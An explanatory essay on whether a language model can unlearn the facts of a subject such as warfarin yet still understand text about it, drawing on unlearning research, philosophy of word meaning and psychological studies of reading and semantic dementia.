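# Can a language model lose the facts of a subject and still understand text about it?

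## What would it mean to lose a fact but still understand text about it?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. It can answer a question about medicine or football from what it learned in training or from a document the user pastes in with the question. Researchers have been trying to remove a model's ability to answer from training on a chosen subject while keeping its ability to answer from a document. Such a model could no longer supply facts about a particular drug from its training, but it would understand an article about that drug as well as before. Whether anyone can build one depends on how separate knowing facts is from understanding language, which people debated long before language models existed.

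### Where a model keeps a fact

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network, the kind of program behind these models, as layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. The strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets these weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, which reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. If a model gives "Budapest" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of Hungary is", the penalty is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Developers usually follow pretraining with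 fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on narrower material.

That penalty does not distinguish facts from grammar. A model lowers it by learning that "capital" goes with "is", not "are", and also by learning that Hungary's capital is Budapest. It stores both in the same set of weights.

A model's weights stay fixed after training. When a user supplies a text, called the prompt, the network computes a new set of numbers, called activations, as the text passes through its layers. Stored knowledge means the facts that a model can produce from its weights without help from the prompt. A fact in the prompt affects the answer only through the activations. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of football's World Cup. Argentina held the title until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model whose training ended before then will name Argentina as champion. A line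 about the final at the top of the prompt can correct the answer without changing the weights.

However, both routes depend on the model's weights. The model needs them to understand the line about Spain, so changing the weights to remove a fact may also damage its ability to understand text.

### One sentence about a patient

A doctor immediately understands the sentence "Her bleeding began after fluconazole was added to her warfarin." Understanding it draws on several kinds of knowledge, and a model could in principle lose some of them and keep the rest.

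Understanding grammar requires the least knowledge of the subject. A reader has to see that "after" puts two events in order and that both uses of "her" probably refer to the same woman. This takes no pharmacology, and a reader can do it just as well with "Her bleeding began after brenidol was added to her morvate", where the drug names are invented.

The reader also needs to know that both words name things given to a patient. The reader can infer most of this from the invented version too, since something added to a bleeding woman's morvate is very likely a medicine. Philosophers disagree over whether "warfarin is a drug" is a fact about the world or part of what the word means.

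Warfarin slows clotting, and doctors prescribe it to prevent dangerous clots, for example after heart-valve replacement, as the case report *Effects of changing the timing of warfarin administration in combination with fluconazole* explains. The wording of the sentence gives only a hint of this.

The least familiar fact is that fluconazole, an antifungal drug, slows the breakdown of warfarin. According to *Pharmacological Management of Oral and Esophageal Candidiasis*, warfarin is a mixture of two forms, one more than five times as potent as the other, and an enzyme called CYP2C9 breaks down most of the potent form. Fluconazole inhibits that enzyme, so more of the potent form stays in the blood and the risk of bleeding goes up.

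The last step is to infer that the combination caused the bleeding, since the sentence gives only the order of events. A doctor can infer this from the two medical facts, but a reader with no medical knowledge would probably guess the same thing, because people who write "this began after that" usually mean that the earlier event caused the later one. "What caused her bleeding?" is therefore a poor test question, because the sentence's wording alone suggests the answer.

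There are more detailed facts to know about warfarin. The woman in the case report took both drugs, and her clotting time lengthened markedly after she began taking them together in the morning instead of hours apart. Many people understand the warfarin sentence perfectly well without knowing that timing might matter. "Losing warfarin" could therefore mean losing knowledge of the timing, the enzyme, the effect on clotting, or the fact that it is a drug. Reading comprehension would probably suffer more as the loss reached more basic facts.

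### Two kinds of test

In a closed-book test, a model answers questions without being given a passage that contains the answer. One such question is "Which enzyme does fluconazole block, so that warfarin stays in the body longer?" The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student who must memorise everything before the exam. The largest model in the paper, with 11 billion weights, scored 50.1% on a set of trivia questions, while a version with 220 million scored 29.1%.

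In an open-book test, the model gets the same kind of question along with a passage that supplies the facts needed to answer it. For example, the passage might be "Warfarin slows clotting. The enzyme CYP2C9 breaks warfarin down. Fluconazole blocks CYP2C9." The model can answer "Which enzyme does fluconazole block?" by copying from the passage. A harder question is "Her doctors stop the fluconazole and keep the warfarin dose the same. Will her blood now clot faster or slower than when she took both?" The answer is "faster", but the passage doesn't contain that answer. The model has to work out that the enzyme recovers, warfarin levels fall and clotting speeds up. A model that can answer only the first question can copy from the passage, which is much less than understanding it.

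### Ways to take facts out, and reasons to

The forget set is the data whose content a model should lose, and the retain set is the data on which it should perform as well as before. In the warfarin case, the forget set might contain articles on warfarin, and the retain set might contain articles on other drugs and general text.

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set, the data to be unlearned. Training a new model on everything else would achieve this, but it is too expensive for large models, so researchers look for shortcuts. The crudest is to reverse training on the forget set, changing the weights to increase the model's error on that data instead of reducing it.

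Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text before training, so the weights hold no knowledge from that text for anyone to recover. But the developer has to decide in advance what to remove, and an article on warfarin also teaches a model a fair amount about enzymes and medical prose.

People want this separation for different reasons. Privacy is perhaps the clearest case. Someone may have the right to make a company erase their income from a model, and may later paste their own tax records into the same model and expect useful help. Peng and colleagues make the same argument for copyrighted books. Copyright holders also have a newer argument about the weights themselves. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that a Munich court found the music generator Suno had infringed copyright by memorising songs inside its model, among other acts. The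 ruling contradicts an earlier British one on that point, and neither case concerned a language model, so it is hard to say how widely the reasoning will apply.

Developers who worry about misuse want models that lack hazardous knowledge but remain useful to scientists. A model that can still understand text about a hazardous subject is more useful to scientists, but it could also help anyone who already has a dangerous document to understand it. Other researchers want models that follow their sources. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) pursues this by training on anonymised text, so that the model has few facts of its own that could conflict with the document it is given.

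### The four possible outcomes

Suppose someone tries to remove warfarin from a model and then gives it both kinds of test.

| Facts about warfarin | Reading about warfarin | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The removal failed. |
| Lost | Kept | Reading can survive the loss of these facts, at least as far as the questions go. |
| Lost | Lost | Reading depended on the facts, or the removal did wider damage. |
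| Kept | Lost | Recall can survive the loss of reading. |

The result in the third row has three possible explanations. The model may have needed the missing facts in order to read the passage. The procedure may have made it worse at reading in general, which testing it on passages about unrelated subjects would reveal. Or it may have learned to fail whenever the word "warfarin" appears, whatever the passage contains. Invented names help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the model fails with the real names but answers correctly about morvate and brenidol in a passage with exactly the same structure. It never had any facts about morvate, so missing facts are unlikely to explain the failure, which then comes from its response to the word "warfarin".

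A model can fail a closed-book test on a fact that is still in its weights but harder to retrieve, so failing the test doesn't prove that the fact is lost.

### What to compare the scores with

An open-book score after unlearning is hard to interpret without the intact model's score on the same questions. A score of 70% would show little loss of reading ability if the intact model scored 72%, but a large loss if it scored 95%. Peng and colleagues therefore give each model the same questions and passages before and after unlearning. A model trained on filtered text has no earlier, unfiltered version, so the fair comparison is with a twin trained in the same way on unfiltered text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) uses matched pairs of this kind. On one set of closed-book questions, a normal model with three billion weights scored 39.7% and its anonymised twin scored 1.9%.

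Even in a fair comparison, an intact model seems to get part of its open-book score from memory. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models whose training text was open to inspection, always supplying a passage that contained the answer. At every size, the models did better when the answer had also appeared in their training text, though some of that gain may have come from those questions being easier in other ways. If memory does contribute, a model that has lost its facts will score a little lower even if it reads as well as before.

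Altering the passage avoids this problem. If one word of the warfarin passage is changed so that it reads "Fluconazole boosts CYP2C9", the right answer to the same question about stopping fluconazole changes from "faster" to "slower". The enzyme had been clearing warfarin unusually quickly, and now more of the drug stays in the blood. (The altered passage is false of fluconazole, but some real drugs do act on warfarin this way.) A model that still answers "faster" is either remembering or reasoning badly. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) used swaps of this sort and found that models fine-tuned on one set of news questions reverted to the answer from their training up to 75% of the time.

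A model can seem to follow an altered passage only because it never knew the original fact. Fouilhé and colleagues ran prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" on 31 models and recorded whether each model then gave the remembered capital or the one in the prompt. They also tested other subjects, including who wrote which book. Some smaller models almost never gave the remembered author. When the researchers removed the false statement and just asked for the author, several of those models got none right, so they had no remembered answer to give. A test with an altered passage therefore needs a closed-book baseline, which asks the same question without the passage. It also needs more than one wording, since a change of phrasing alone could shift how often a model gave the remembered answer by as much as 95 percentage points.

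Testing with altered passages can also be unfair to the intact model. It may understand the passage but reject it because it conflicts with the facts the model has stored, much as a pharmacist would. A model that has forgotten warfarin has no such conflict and might even score higher. Invented facts avoid this problem. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a passage that differ in one made-up detail and asks the same question about each. Neither answer is stored in the model, so a model that gets both right has almost certainly used the text.

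### Why a loss in one direction proves little

If the tests come out as the developers hope, with the facts gone and the reading intact, that would not by itself show that the model keeps facts and reading ability in separate places. Psychologists who study brain damage have been wary of this kind of inference for decades. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) point out that many people who can walk normally can hardly run. Nobody infers from this that walking and running use separate organs, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs. Recalling "CYP2C9" may likewise demand more of a model than using it when the passage supplies it. Mild damage to one shared system could therefore remove the ability to do the harder task and spare the easier one.

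Losses in both directions are stronger evidence that two abilities are separate. A broken leg stops someone running but not throwing, while a broken arm does the reverse. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Suppose closed-book and open-book scores depend only on one quantity, and neither score ever falls when that quantity rises. If a model's closed-book score is lower after treatment A than after treatment B, A must have left less of the quantity. If its open-book score is lower after B than after A, B must have left less. These can't both be true, so the two scores can't depend on a single quantity in this way. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove a result of this form for measures of visual awareness.

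That rules out a single common cause, but it does not establish two separate parts. Chater and Ganis worked through the ways of damaging a simple electronic memory circuit that could either repeat its input or hold on to one item. Five kinds of damage destroyed only the repeating and nine destroyed only the holding, although no part of the circuit was dedicated to either task. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar in a small neural network trained on a rule with some exceptions. Cutting one connection produced errors on 50% of the exceptions and 0.4% of the regular cases; cutting another produced errors on 41.5% of the regular cases and none of the exceptions. They caution that single connections matter far more in a network this small than in a large one.

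There is already good evidence that language models can show the less familiar pattern, losing the ability to use what they read while keeping their facts. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They disabled 50 of them in a model called Qwen3-8B and asked it questions whose answers depended on the meaning of a statement buried in a long text. The model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads at random had little effect. Yet the model could still do arithmetic and answer questions such as which country Paris belongs to about as well as before. It must have understood those questions to answer them, so the damage seems to have affected its use of information from a long text while preserving much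 of its grasp of language. This result doesn't show whether the model would also have failed on three short sentences about warfarin.

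## Is knowing what a word means already knowing facts about the world?

If knowing what a word means already involves knowing facts, then nobody can remove all of a reader's facts and leave the reader's understanding intact. The argument runs as follows:

1. Understanding a text requires knowing what its words mean.
2. Knowing what a word means requires some true beliefs about what it names.
3. So anyone who removes every fact from a reader also removes the reader's understanding.

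The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is about losing every fact. Someone who wants a model to forget warfarin wants to remove only the facts about that drug, so it matters how many facts each word requires and whether unlearning would remove those same facts. The argument doesn't settle either question, and both of its premises are too strong.

### Sentences with unknown words

Readers cope with unknown words all the time. The sentence about brenidol and morvate was easy enough to follow, even though both names were invented. Readers' lack of knowledge shows when they are asked, for example, whether the woman's doctors should have expected the bleeding.

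Kripke discusses the sentence "Quarks are called 'quarks'" in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970. Anyone who knows how English speakers use "is called" can tell that the sentence is true, provided that "quarks" means something, even if they have no idea what a quark is. But a person who doesn't know what a quark is doesn't know what truth the sentence expresses. So someone can correctly judge that a sentence is true without understanding it.

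A reader can also get a word's meaning from the text itself. Someone who has never heard of morvate can follow much of a passage that opens with "Morvate is a drug that slows clotting". But they need to know what "drug" and "clotting" mean, or have those words explained too, and no text can explain all its words. Readers therefore have to bring some word knowledge with them, though most of what they need for an article on warfarin could come from texts about other things.

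### Could a reader keep the definitions and lose the facts?

One reply to the argument is that knowing a word's meaning isn't factual knowledge. "Bachelors are unmarried men" seems true because of what "bachelor" means, whereas researchers would have to find out whether bachelors die younger than married men. Philosophers call truths of meaning analytic and truths of fact synthetic. If the two are separate, someone could in principle delete everything about warfarin from a language model except the word's dictionary definition.

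Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that nobody had managed to separate knowing what a word means from knowing facts about the world. He accepted logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true whatever "man" and "married" mean. His objection concerned sentences like "No bachelor is married", which becomes a logical truth only if one replaces "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". Explaining why it is true therefore requires explaining what makes two expressions synonyms.

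A dictionary can't explain what makes two expressions synonyms, because its editors report synonyms that people already use. Another suggestion is that two expressions are synonyms if swapping one for the other never makes a true sentence false. But suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and every creature with a kidney has a heart. In a language that only describes how things are, swapping "creature with a heart" for "creature with a kidney" would then never make a true sentence false, although the two differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" would separate them, since it isn't necessary that creatures with hearts have kidneys. However, "necessarily" does this only if it means something like "as an analytic truth", which is the idea that needed explaining. Quine found a similar problem in artificial languages whose inventors list the analytic sentences, because a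 list doesn't explain what its sentences have in common.

Quine also explained why people believe in the distinction. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also if "killed" happened to mean "begat". This can lead people to infer that the truth of every sentence has a part that comes from language and a part that comes from the world, and that in analytic sentences the second part is empty. Quine thought it was nonsense to look for these two parts in a single sentence. He held that people test their beliefs against experience as a body, and when something doesn't fit, they can choose which belief to give up. They would give up a belief about brick houses on Elm Street much more readily than a law of logic, but Quine noted that dropping a law of logic had been proposed as a way to simplify quantum mechanics.

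If Quine is right, "Warfarin is a drug" and "Fluconazole blocks CYP2C9" are the same kind of belief, though people would give up the first much less readily. There would be no separate store of definitions to keep when the facts are removed. But that difference in degree may be enough for someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of the enzyme and keep its knowledge that warfarin is a drug.

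### Disbelief and incomprehension

*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) replied that Quine had set an unreasonable standard. Perhaps no one can define "analytic" without using related terms, but the same may be true of "morally wrong" and "blameworthy", and few people conclude that those are meaningless. Philosophers who have learned the word "analytic" from some examples also largely agree about new ones, which would be odd if there were no difference between analytic statements and others.

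They illustrated the difference with two remarks about a neighbour's child. If someone says that the three-year-old next door understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, listeners won't believe it. But they would have to accept the claim if the child explained the theory, answered questions about it and criticised it. If the speaker says instead that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that this is neither a joke nor a figure of speech, listeners will suspect that the speaker doesn't know what one of the words means. Whatever child the speaker produced, the listeners would at most say that they now understood what the remark meant.

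The same test sorts some claims about warfarin but not others. If a nurse says that fluconazole has no effect on warfarin, her colleagues will think she is wrong about pharmacology. If she says that warfarin is a kind of bandage, they will think she has mixed up the word. If she says that warfarin helps blood to clot, they could reasonably think either. Grice and Strawson allowed that some sentences might be impossible to sort, but denied that this made the clear cases any less clear.

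They were also willing to grant Quine's claim that people could give up any sentence they now hold true. But they distinguished between admitting that a sentence is false and changing what its words mean. If English speakers started using "adult" for anyone who can read, the sentence "Some three-year-olds are adults" would become true, but nobody would have discovered anything about children.

Their reply seems right that people can often tell ignorance of a word from ignorance of a fact. But deleting the facts and keeping the definitions would also require a list of the truths that are part of each word's meaning, which Grice and Strawson don't provide.

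### Elms, beeches and tigers

In *The Meaning of 'Meaning'*, Putnam (1975) asked how much a speaker has to know, and used his own ignorance as an example. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and thought of each only as a common deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and not to beeches. Putnam then imagined a distant planet where people use the two words the other way round, and where he has an exact double with all the same thoughts. When the double says "elm", he is talking about beeches. So what a word applies to can't depend only on what is in the speaker's head.

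Speakers rely partly on other people's knowledge for what a word means. Many people who buy or wear gold rings can't test whether a ring is gold, and rely on others who can. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. The community as a whole has the knowledge that fixes what "gold" applies to, but most of its members have only some of it.

However, a speaker must know something about what a word refers to. Putnam describes someone who knows only that tigers are physical objects. This person could say "Tigers have mass" and be talking about tigers. But someone who might point at a snowball and ask "Is that a tiger?" hasn't learned the word. To have learned it, a speaker needs what Putnam calls the stereotype, a conventional idea of what a typical tiger is like, including its stripes.

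How much people must know about a thing to count as knowing the word for it varies by word and by community. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but not elms from beeches. Putnam thought the stereotype for "molybdenum" might be only that it is a metal. He also imagined a tribe whose members say that anyone who can't recognise an elm doesn't know the word.

Stereotypes don't have to be true, which is a problem for the premise that word meaning requires true beliefs. Speakers in colonial New England associated "witch" with pacts with Satan, and could talk to one another about witches without difficulty. Putnam's other example was gold, whose stereotype includes the colour yellow, although he wrote that pure gold is nearly white. Pure gold is in fact yellow, but his mistake helps his case, since he knew the word while holding a false belief about gold. He did think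 that most stereotypes must be fairly accurate, or people could hardly communicate.

This account avoids much of Quine's objection. Albino tigers are still tigers, so "Tigers are striped" isn't true by definition, but English speakers expect one another to know that the typical tiger has stripes. Putnam agreed with much of Quine's objection, but thought that a few sentences are analytic and that Quine was wrong to extend the objection to the whole idea of meaning.

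Putnam's account is weak on what a stereotype contains. He proposed an idealised experiment in which an adult who is fluent except for the word "tiger" asks people what it means. If stripes belong to the stereotype, people should typically mention them. But they may also mention things a speaker doesn't need to know, and Putnam was unsure whether living in jungles was an obligatory part of the stereotype. Platts, in *Kind Words and Understanding*, complains that Putnam's approach is almost deliberately vague, which is a fair complaint for anyone who wants to measure the minimum a speaker must know.

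### Names

Proper names require even less knowledge. Kripke argued against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer. He observed that many people could say only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something". That description fits Murray Gell-Mann, another leading physicist of the time, equally well, but these people were still talking about Feynman when they used his name.

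People may also have false beliefs about the person a name refers to. Kripke often heard people say that Einstein's most famous achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. They were still referring to Einstein, but what they said about him was false. Kripke also imagined that a man named Schmidt had proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and that the logician Kurt Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. If all someone believes about Gödel is that he proved this result, the theory implies that this person has been referring to Schmidt all along, which seems plainly wrong. Kripke proposed instead that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to the person who bears it. Later speakers can refer to that person without remembering where the name came from.

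These cases show how little a speaker needs to know to refer to someone. Understanding may take more. Putnam himself noted that one can use a person's name correctly while knowing almost nothing about that person, but that using the word "tiger" correctly requires knowing more about tigers. Drug names seem to fall between the two. A patient who knows warfarin only as one of her tablets refers to the same drug as her cardiologist does, and she fully understands "Take your warfarin at six". But she would learn little more from "Her bleeding began after fluconazole was added to her warfarin" than from the same sentence with "brenidol" and "morvate" in place of the drug names.

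### Relating words to words and words to things

Putnam could say what sort of thing an elm was, but he couldn't pick one out. Marconi (1995), in *On the Structure of Lexical Competence*, treats these as two abilities. Inferential competence is knowledge of how words relate to one another. It lets someone who hears that there is an elm in the garden infer that the garden has a tree and that the tree will lose its leaves. Referential competence is knowledge of how words relate to the world through perception, and it lets someone in the garden point to the elm. Reports of patients with brain damage fit the idea that people can lose either ability and keep the other, according to *Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence*, a review of the evidence.

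Marconi's book *Lexical Competence* (1997) is about what it takes for a person or a computer system to know what words mean. Standard formal theories of language don't explain this. According to The Brains Blog's summary of the book's argument, they derive the meanings of sentences from the meanings of words, but don't explain the meanings of the words.

A system that receives only text can't point to an elm, so it has to rely on inferential competence to read. A reader can follow an article about warfarin without being able to recognise a warfarin tablet. But meanings and facts are hardest to tell apart in inferential competence. The inference from "She takes warfarin" to "Her blood clots more slowly" seems to be part of knowing the word, but it also relies on the main medical fact about the drug.

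### Dictionary or encyclopaedia?

Linguists have had much the same dispute in other terms. They ask whether speakers have something like a mental dictionary, containing what they know about a word just from knowing the language, and a separate encyclopaedia, containing everything else they know about what the word refers to.

Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor argued in 1963 that a theory of meaning should leave out facts about the world. They compared "Should we take the lion back to the zoo?" with "Should we take the bus back to the zoo?" Readers assume that the lion will stay at the zoo and that the bus is only transport. They can tell because they know that zoos keep lions, which is hardly part of the meaning of "take" or "back". Almost any fact could help readers understand some sentence, so a theory of meaning that included such facts would end up having to include everything people know.

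In 1980, John Haiman examined several proposed ways of separating the dictionary (what words mean) from the encyclopaedia (facts about the world), including the distinctions between essential and accidental properties and between analytic and synthetic truths. He argued that none of them worked. García Velasco (2007), in *Lexical Competence and Functional Discourse Grammar*, questions whether speakers have detailed definitions for most words, and whether those definitions are similar from one speaker to another. If they don't have such definitions, or the definitions differ, it is unclear what a shared mental dictionary would contain.

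The lion example may matter more for reading than the outcome of this dispute. Even if Katz and Fodor are right that a mental dictionary exists, a reader who kept all of it but lost their knowledge of facts about the world would misunderstand many ordinary sentences.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal from functional competence in both people and models, based on evidence that the human brain handles language and other thinking in different places. Formal competence means getting sounds, word forms, grammar and the use of words right. A speaker with formal competence knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the noun nearest the verb is singular, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York"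 but not "a days". Functional competence means using language to do things in the world, which draws on facts, reasoning and models of situations and people.

Knowing what a word means is partly formal competence and partly functional. Mahowald and colleagues count knowing enough about a word's meaning to see where it can go in a sentence as formal. They write that whether meaning in general is formal or functional depends on the kind of meaning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the two competences in separate parts of models in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They classify using a word correctly according to its part of speech, category or meaning as formal, and general conceptual knowledge, facts and common sense as functional.

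The word "warfarin" shows how hard it can be to separate formal failures from functional ones. "She warfarined before breakfast" is a formal failure, because it uses a noun as a verb. Not knowing which enzyme breaks warfarin down is a functional failure. "The surgeon gave her warfarin to stop the bleeding" is harder to classify. The grammar is fine and a drug name fits there, but warfarin makes bleeding worse. The failure is formal if slowing clotting is part of what "warfarin" means, because the writer has then misused a word, and functional if it is a fact about the drug. Replacing "warfarin" with "an anticoagulant", which means a substance that slows clotting, makes the mistake look much more like a misused word, yet the writer may be missing the same information in both sentences.

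Even the fact that warfarin is a drug may not be part of what the word means. Warfarin was a rat poison before it was a medicine, and a farmer who knew it only as a poison would still know what the word means.

Researchers' findings depend on where they place the border between knowing a language and knowing facts about the world. Suppose a model that has unlearned warfarin writes the sentence about the surgeon. A researcher who tests only grammar will find the model's formal competence intact, while one who also tests whether it uses words correctly may find some damage.

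### A minimum for each word

A weaker version of the original argument still holds. To know a word, a reader needs some beliefs about the sort of thing it names, and most of them must be roughly right. How much the reader needs to believe varies from almost nothing for a name to a good deal for "tiger". No sharp line separates these beliefs from the rest of what people know about the thing.

How much a reader needs to know also depends on the text. To follow a leaflet on when to take warfarin, a reader needs to know only that it is something people take, which the leaflet makes obvious. "Her doctors stopped her warfarin before the operation" requires more, because the writer leaves out the reason and expects readers to know that warfarin slows clotting. Readers of a pharmacology paper may also need to know which enzyme warfarin blocks.

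Losing the meaning of some words also harms understanding more than losing others. A reader who has lost everything about warfarin can recover the minimum from a clause such as "warfarin, a drug that slows clotting", but only if they still know what "clotting" means. If they don't, they will have the same trouble with every other passage that relies on the word.

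## Can people read about a subject they know little about?

Psychologists have measured how well people understand texts about unfamiliar subjects, and the answer depends on what counts as understanding. The psychologist Walter Kintsch distinguished between the textbase, a reader's record of what a text says, and the situation model, the reader's idea of the situation the text describes. For example, a short report from a baseball game might read, "With one out and a runner on third base, the batter hit a long fly ball. The left fielder caught it, and the Brewers took the lead."

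Someone who has never watched baseball can form a textbase from this. They can report that the fielder caught the ball and that the Brewers then went ahead. A fan also knows how they went ahead. After a fielder catches a fly ball, the runner on third may run for home, and scores if he gets there. The writer leaves this out because most readers of baseball reports know it. If asked who scored, the newcomer might well name the batter, who is out.

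### A half inning of baseball

Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, tested whether knowledge or reading skill matters more for remembering a text. All 624 seventh- and eighth-graders at an American middle school took a baseball quiz, which their teachers read aloud so that poor readers wouldn't be at a disadvantage. The researchers then chose 64 pupils, 16 for each combination of good or poor reading skill and high or low baseball knowledge. "Good" and "high" meant above the 70th percentile, and "poor" and "low" meant below the 30th.

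Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Detroit Tigers. After each of its five parts, the pupil moved wooden players around a model field to act out the events, then described them aloud. At the end the pupil summarised the whole passage. The researchers counted how many of the text's 197 ideas each pupil retold, and how many points each summary shared with summaries by semi-professional players.

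| Group | Correct moves (of 40) | Ideas retold (of 197) | Summary points shared with players (of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 | 10.9 |
| Poor readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 | 9.1 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 | 3.9 |
| Poor readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 | 3.4 |

Recht and Leslie found that poor readers who knew about baseball retold about two-thirds more ideas than good readers who didn't. Knowledge of baseball had a significant effect on every measure, while reading skill had no significant effect.

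The finding about reading skill is less certain than it sounds. Good readers retold about 19 more ideas than poor readers with similar knowledge, and the published figures imply that this difference would have been significant in a test on retelling alone. The researchers tested eight measures together, and when the joint result for skill wasn't significant, they didn't report results for each measure. However, picking one of the eight afterwards makes a chance finding more likely. They mention an earlier study in which good third-grade readers recalled unfamiliar text better than poor ones. Skill probably helps people read about an unfamiliar subject, but in this experiment it helped much less than knowing the game.

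*Some context on context* (2020), an essay on the reading researcher Mark Seidenberg's website, says that many people who cite the baseball study know only a simplified, second-hand version of it. That version leaves out, among other things, that nobody in the study was taught any baseball. Of the 32 pupils who already knew the game, 22 were boys, compared with 10 of the 32 who knew little. The pupils who knew the game probably also liked it more, and bored readers remember less.

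Still, the pupils who knew little about the game took in a fair amount. The good readers among them retold about half as many ideas as good readers who knew the game, but their summaries had only about a third as many points in common with the players' summaries. This fits Kintsch's distinction, since it should be easier to remember what a text says than to see which events mattered. It fits less well that when the pupils sorted sentences from the passage by importance, the gap between the same two groups was much smaller, with scores of 6.4 and 7.6 out of 16.

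Prior beliefs about a subject can also make it harder to learn from a text. In *Learning New Information from Text*, average and poor readers were better at learning completely new information than at correcting a false belief. When the text contradicted what they thought they knew, they tended to answer from their own belief, a problem that readers with no beliefs about the subject don't have.

### How little is too little?

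Tenaha O'Reilly, Zuowei Wang and John Sabatini looked for a minimum level of knowledge in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little* (2019). They gave 3,534 high-school students a test of background knowledge and then a reading test about ecology. They fitted the scores with two straight lines that met at a threshold, which they estimated from the data. Comprehension rose only slightly with knowledge below the threshold (slope β = 0.18) but steeply above it (β = 0.81). In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*, O'Reilly says that a student below the threshold will probably have trouble understanding the text.

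The steep slope above the threshold means that students who knew more still tended to understand more, so passing the threshold didn't mean they knew enough. The flat part below it is harder to interpret. Students who know almost nothing about ecology may guess many of their answers on the knowledge test, and a few lucky guesses would barely predict how well someone reads. Guessing alone could therefore flatten the line. The study also can't show that teaching students ecology would improve their reading, because good readers have probably learned more ecology from books.

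Some words, including "ecosystem" and "habitat", predicted better than others whether a student would be above or below the threshold. It is hard to say whether a student who doesn't know "habitat" lacks vocabulary or knowledge of ecology. Either way, the student will have trouble following a text that uses the term without explaining it.

### Losing concepts and keeping grammar

The pupils in these studies had never learned much about the subject. People with semantic dementia are a closer match for a model after unlearning, because they once had the knowledge and lost it. The disease shrinks the front of the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain and gradually destroys a person's concepts. Elizabeth Warrington described such patients in 1975, and John Hodges, Karalyn Patterson and colleagues described more in 1992. Patients tend to lose the details specific to each concept first, so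 a patient might still know that a zebra is an animal after forgetting that it has stripes.

The patients in *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases* had trouble understanding words and also did badly on tests of meaning that used no words. All 19 still spoke fluently, with their grammar preserved.

Their understanding of grammar can survive too. In *What Role Does the Anterior Temporal Lobe Play in Sentence-level Processing*, Wilson, DeMarco and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 20 patients and 24 healthy people of similar age as they matched spoken sentences to pictures. The sentences used only two nouns ("boy" and "girl"), seven common verbs and three colours. For a sentence such as "The girl is chased by the boy", the wrong picture would show the girl doing the chasing, so knowing the words wasn't enough to choose correctly. Both groups were generally accurate, and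 more complex grammar activated much the same brain regions in both.

So a person can lose many concepts and still work out who did what to whom. But the test deliberately used words that patients were likely to know, so it doesn't show how well they would have followed an article full of words they no longer understood.

Patients' grammar isn't fully intact, either. In *Ever Decreasing Circles*, Meteyard, Quain and Patterson compared how eight patients and eight healthy people talked about events in their lives. The patients made no gross grammatical errors, but they used fewer relative clauses, such as "who I can trust", and fewer of the most complex verb forms. They may have used fewer relative clauses because speakers use these to add detail about a person or thing, and someone who has lost the details has less to add.

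That explanation doesn't work for ILJ, a Spanish patient whom Benedet, Patterson and colleagues followed for 52 months in *‘Non-semantic’ aspects of language in semantic dementia* (2006). According to Meteyard and colleagues, he had trouble producing passive sentences even when asked to. He tended to leave out or replace the auxiliary verb, or give an active sentence instead. Passives are rare in everyday spoken Spanish, but healthy speakers can produce them on request. Benedet and colleagues suggest that damage to his knowledge of word meanings had disrupted other parts of his language, including grammar.

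Meteyard and colleagues describe a study in which 11 patients had difficulty with irregular past tenses, especially those of less common verbs, and the patients who understood fewer words did worse. A typical mistake would be "grinded" for "ground". Jefferies, Rogers and colleagues, in *"Pre-semantic" cognition revisited*, found the same tendency to make exceptions regular across seven tasks, including spelling and copying a picture from memory. Patients seem to keep the rule for making a past tense but lose the exceptions, perhaps because people need to know a word well to remember its irregular forms.

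However, lost concepts may not cause all these problems. Wilson and colleagues found that the shrinkage had spread to areas further back in the temporal lobe that help process grammar. As the disease advances, it could damage concepts and grammar separately, so patients with more of one problem would tend to have more of the other.

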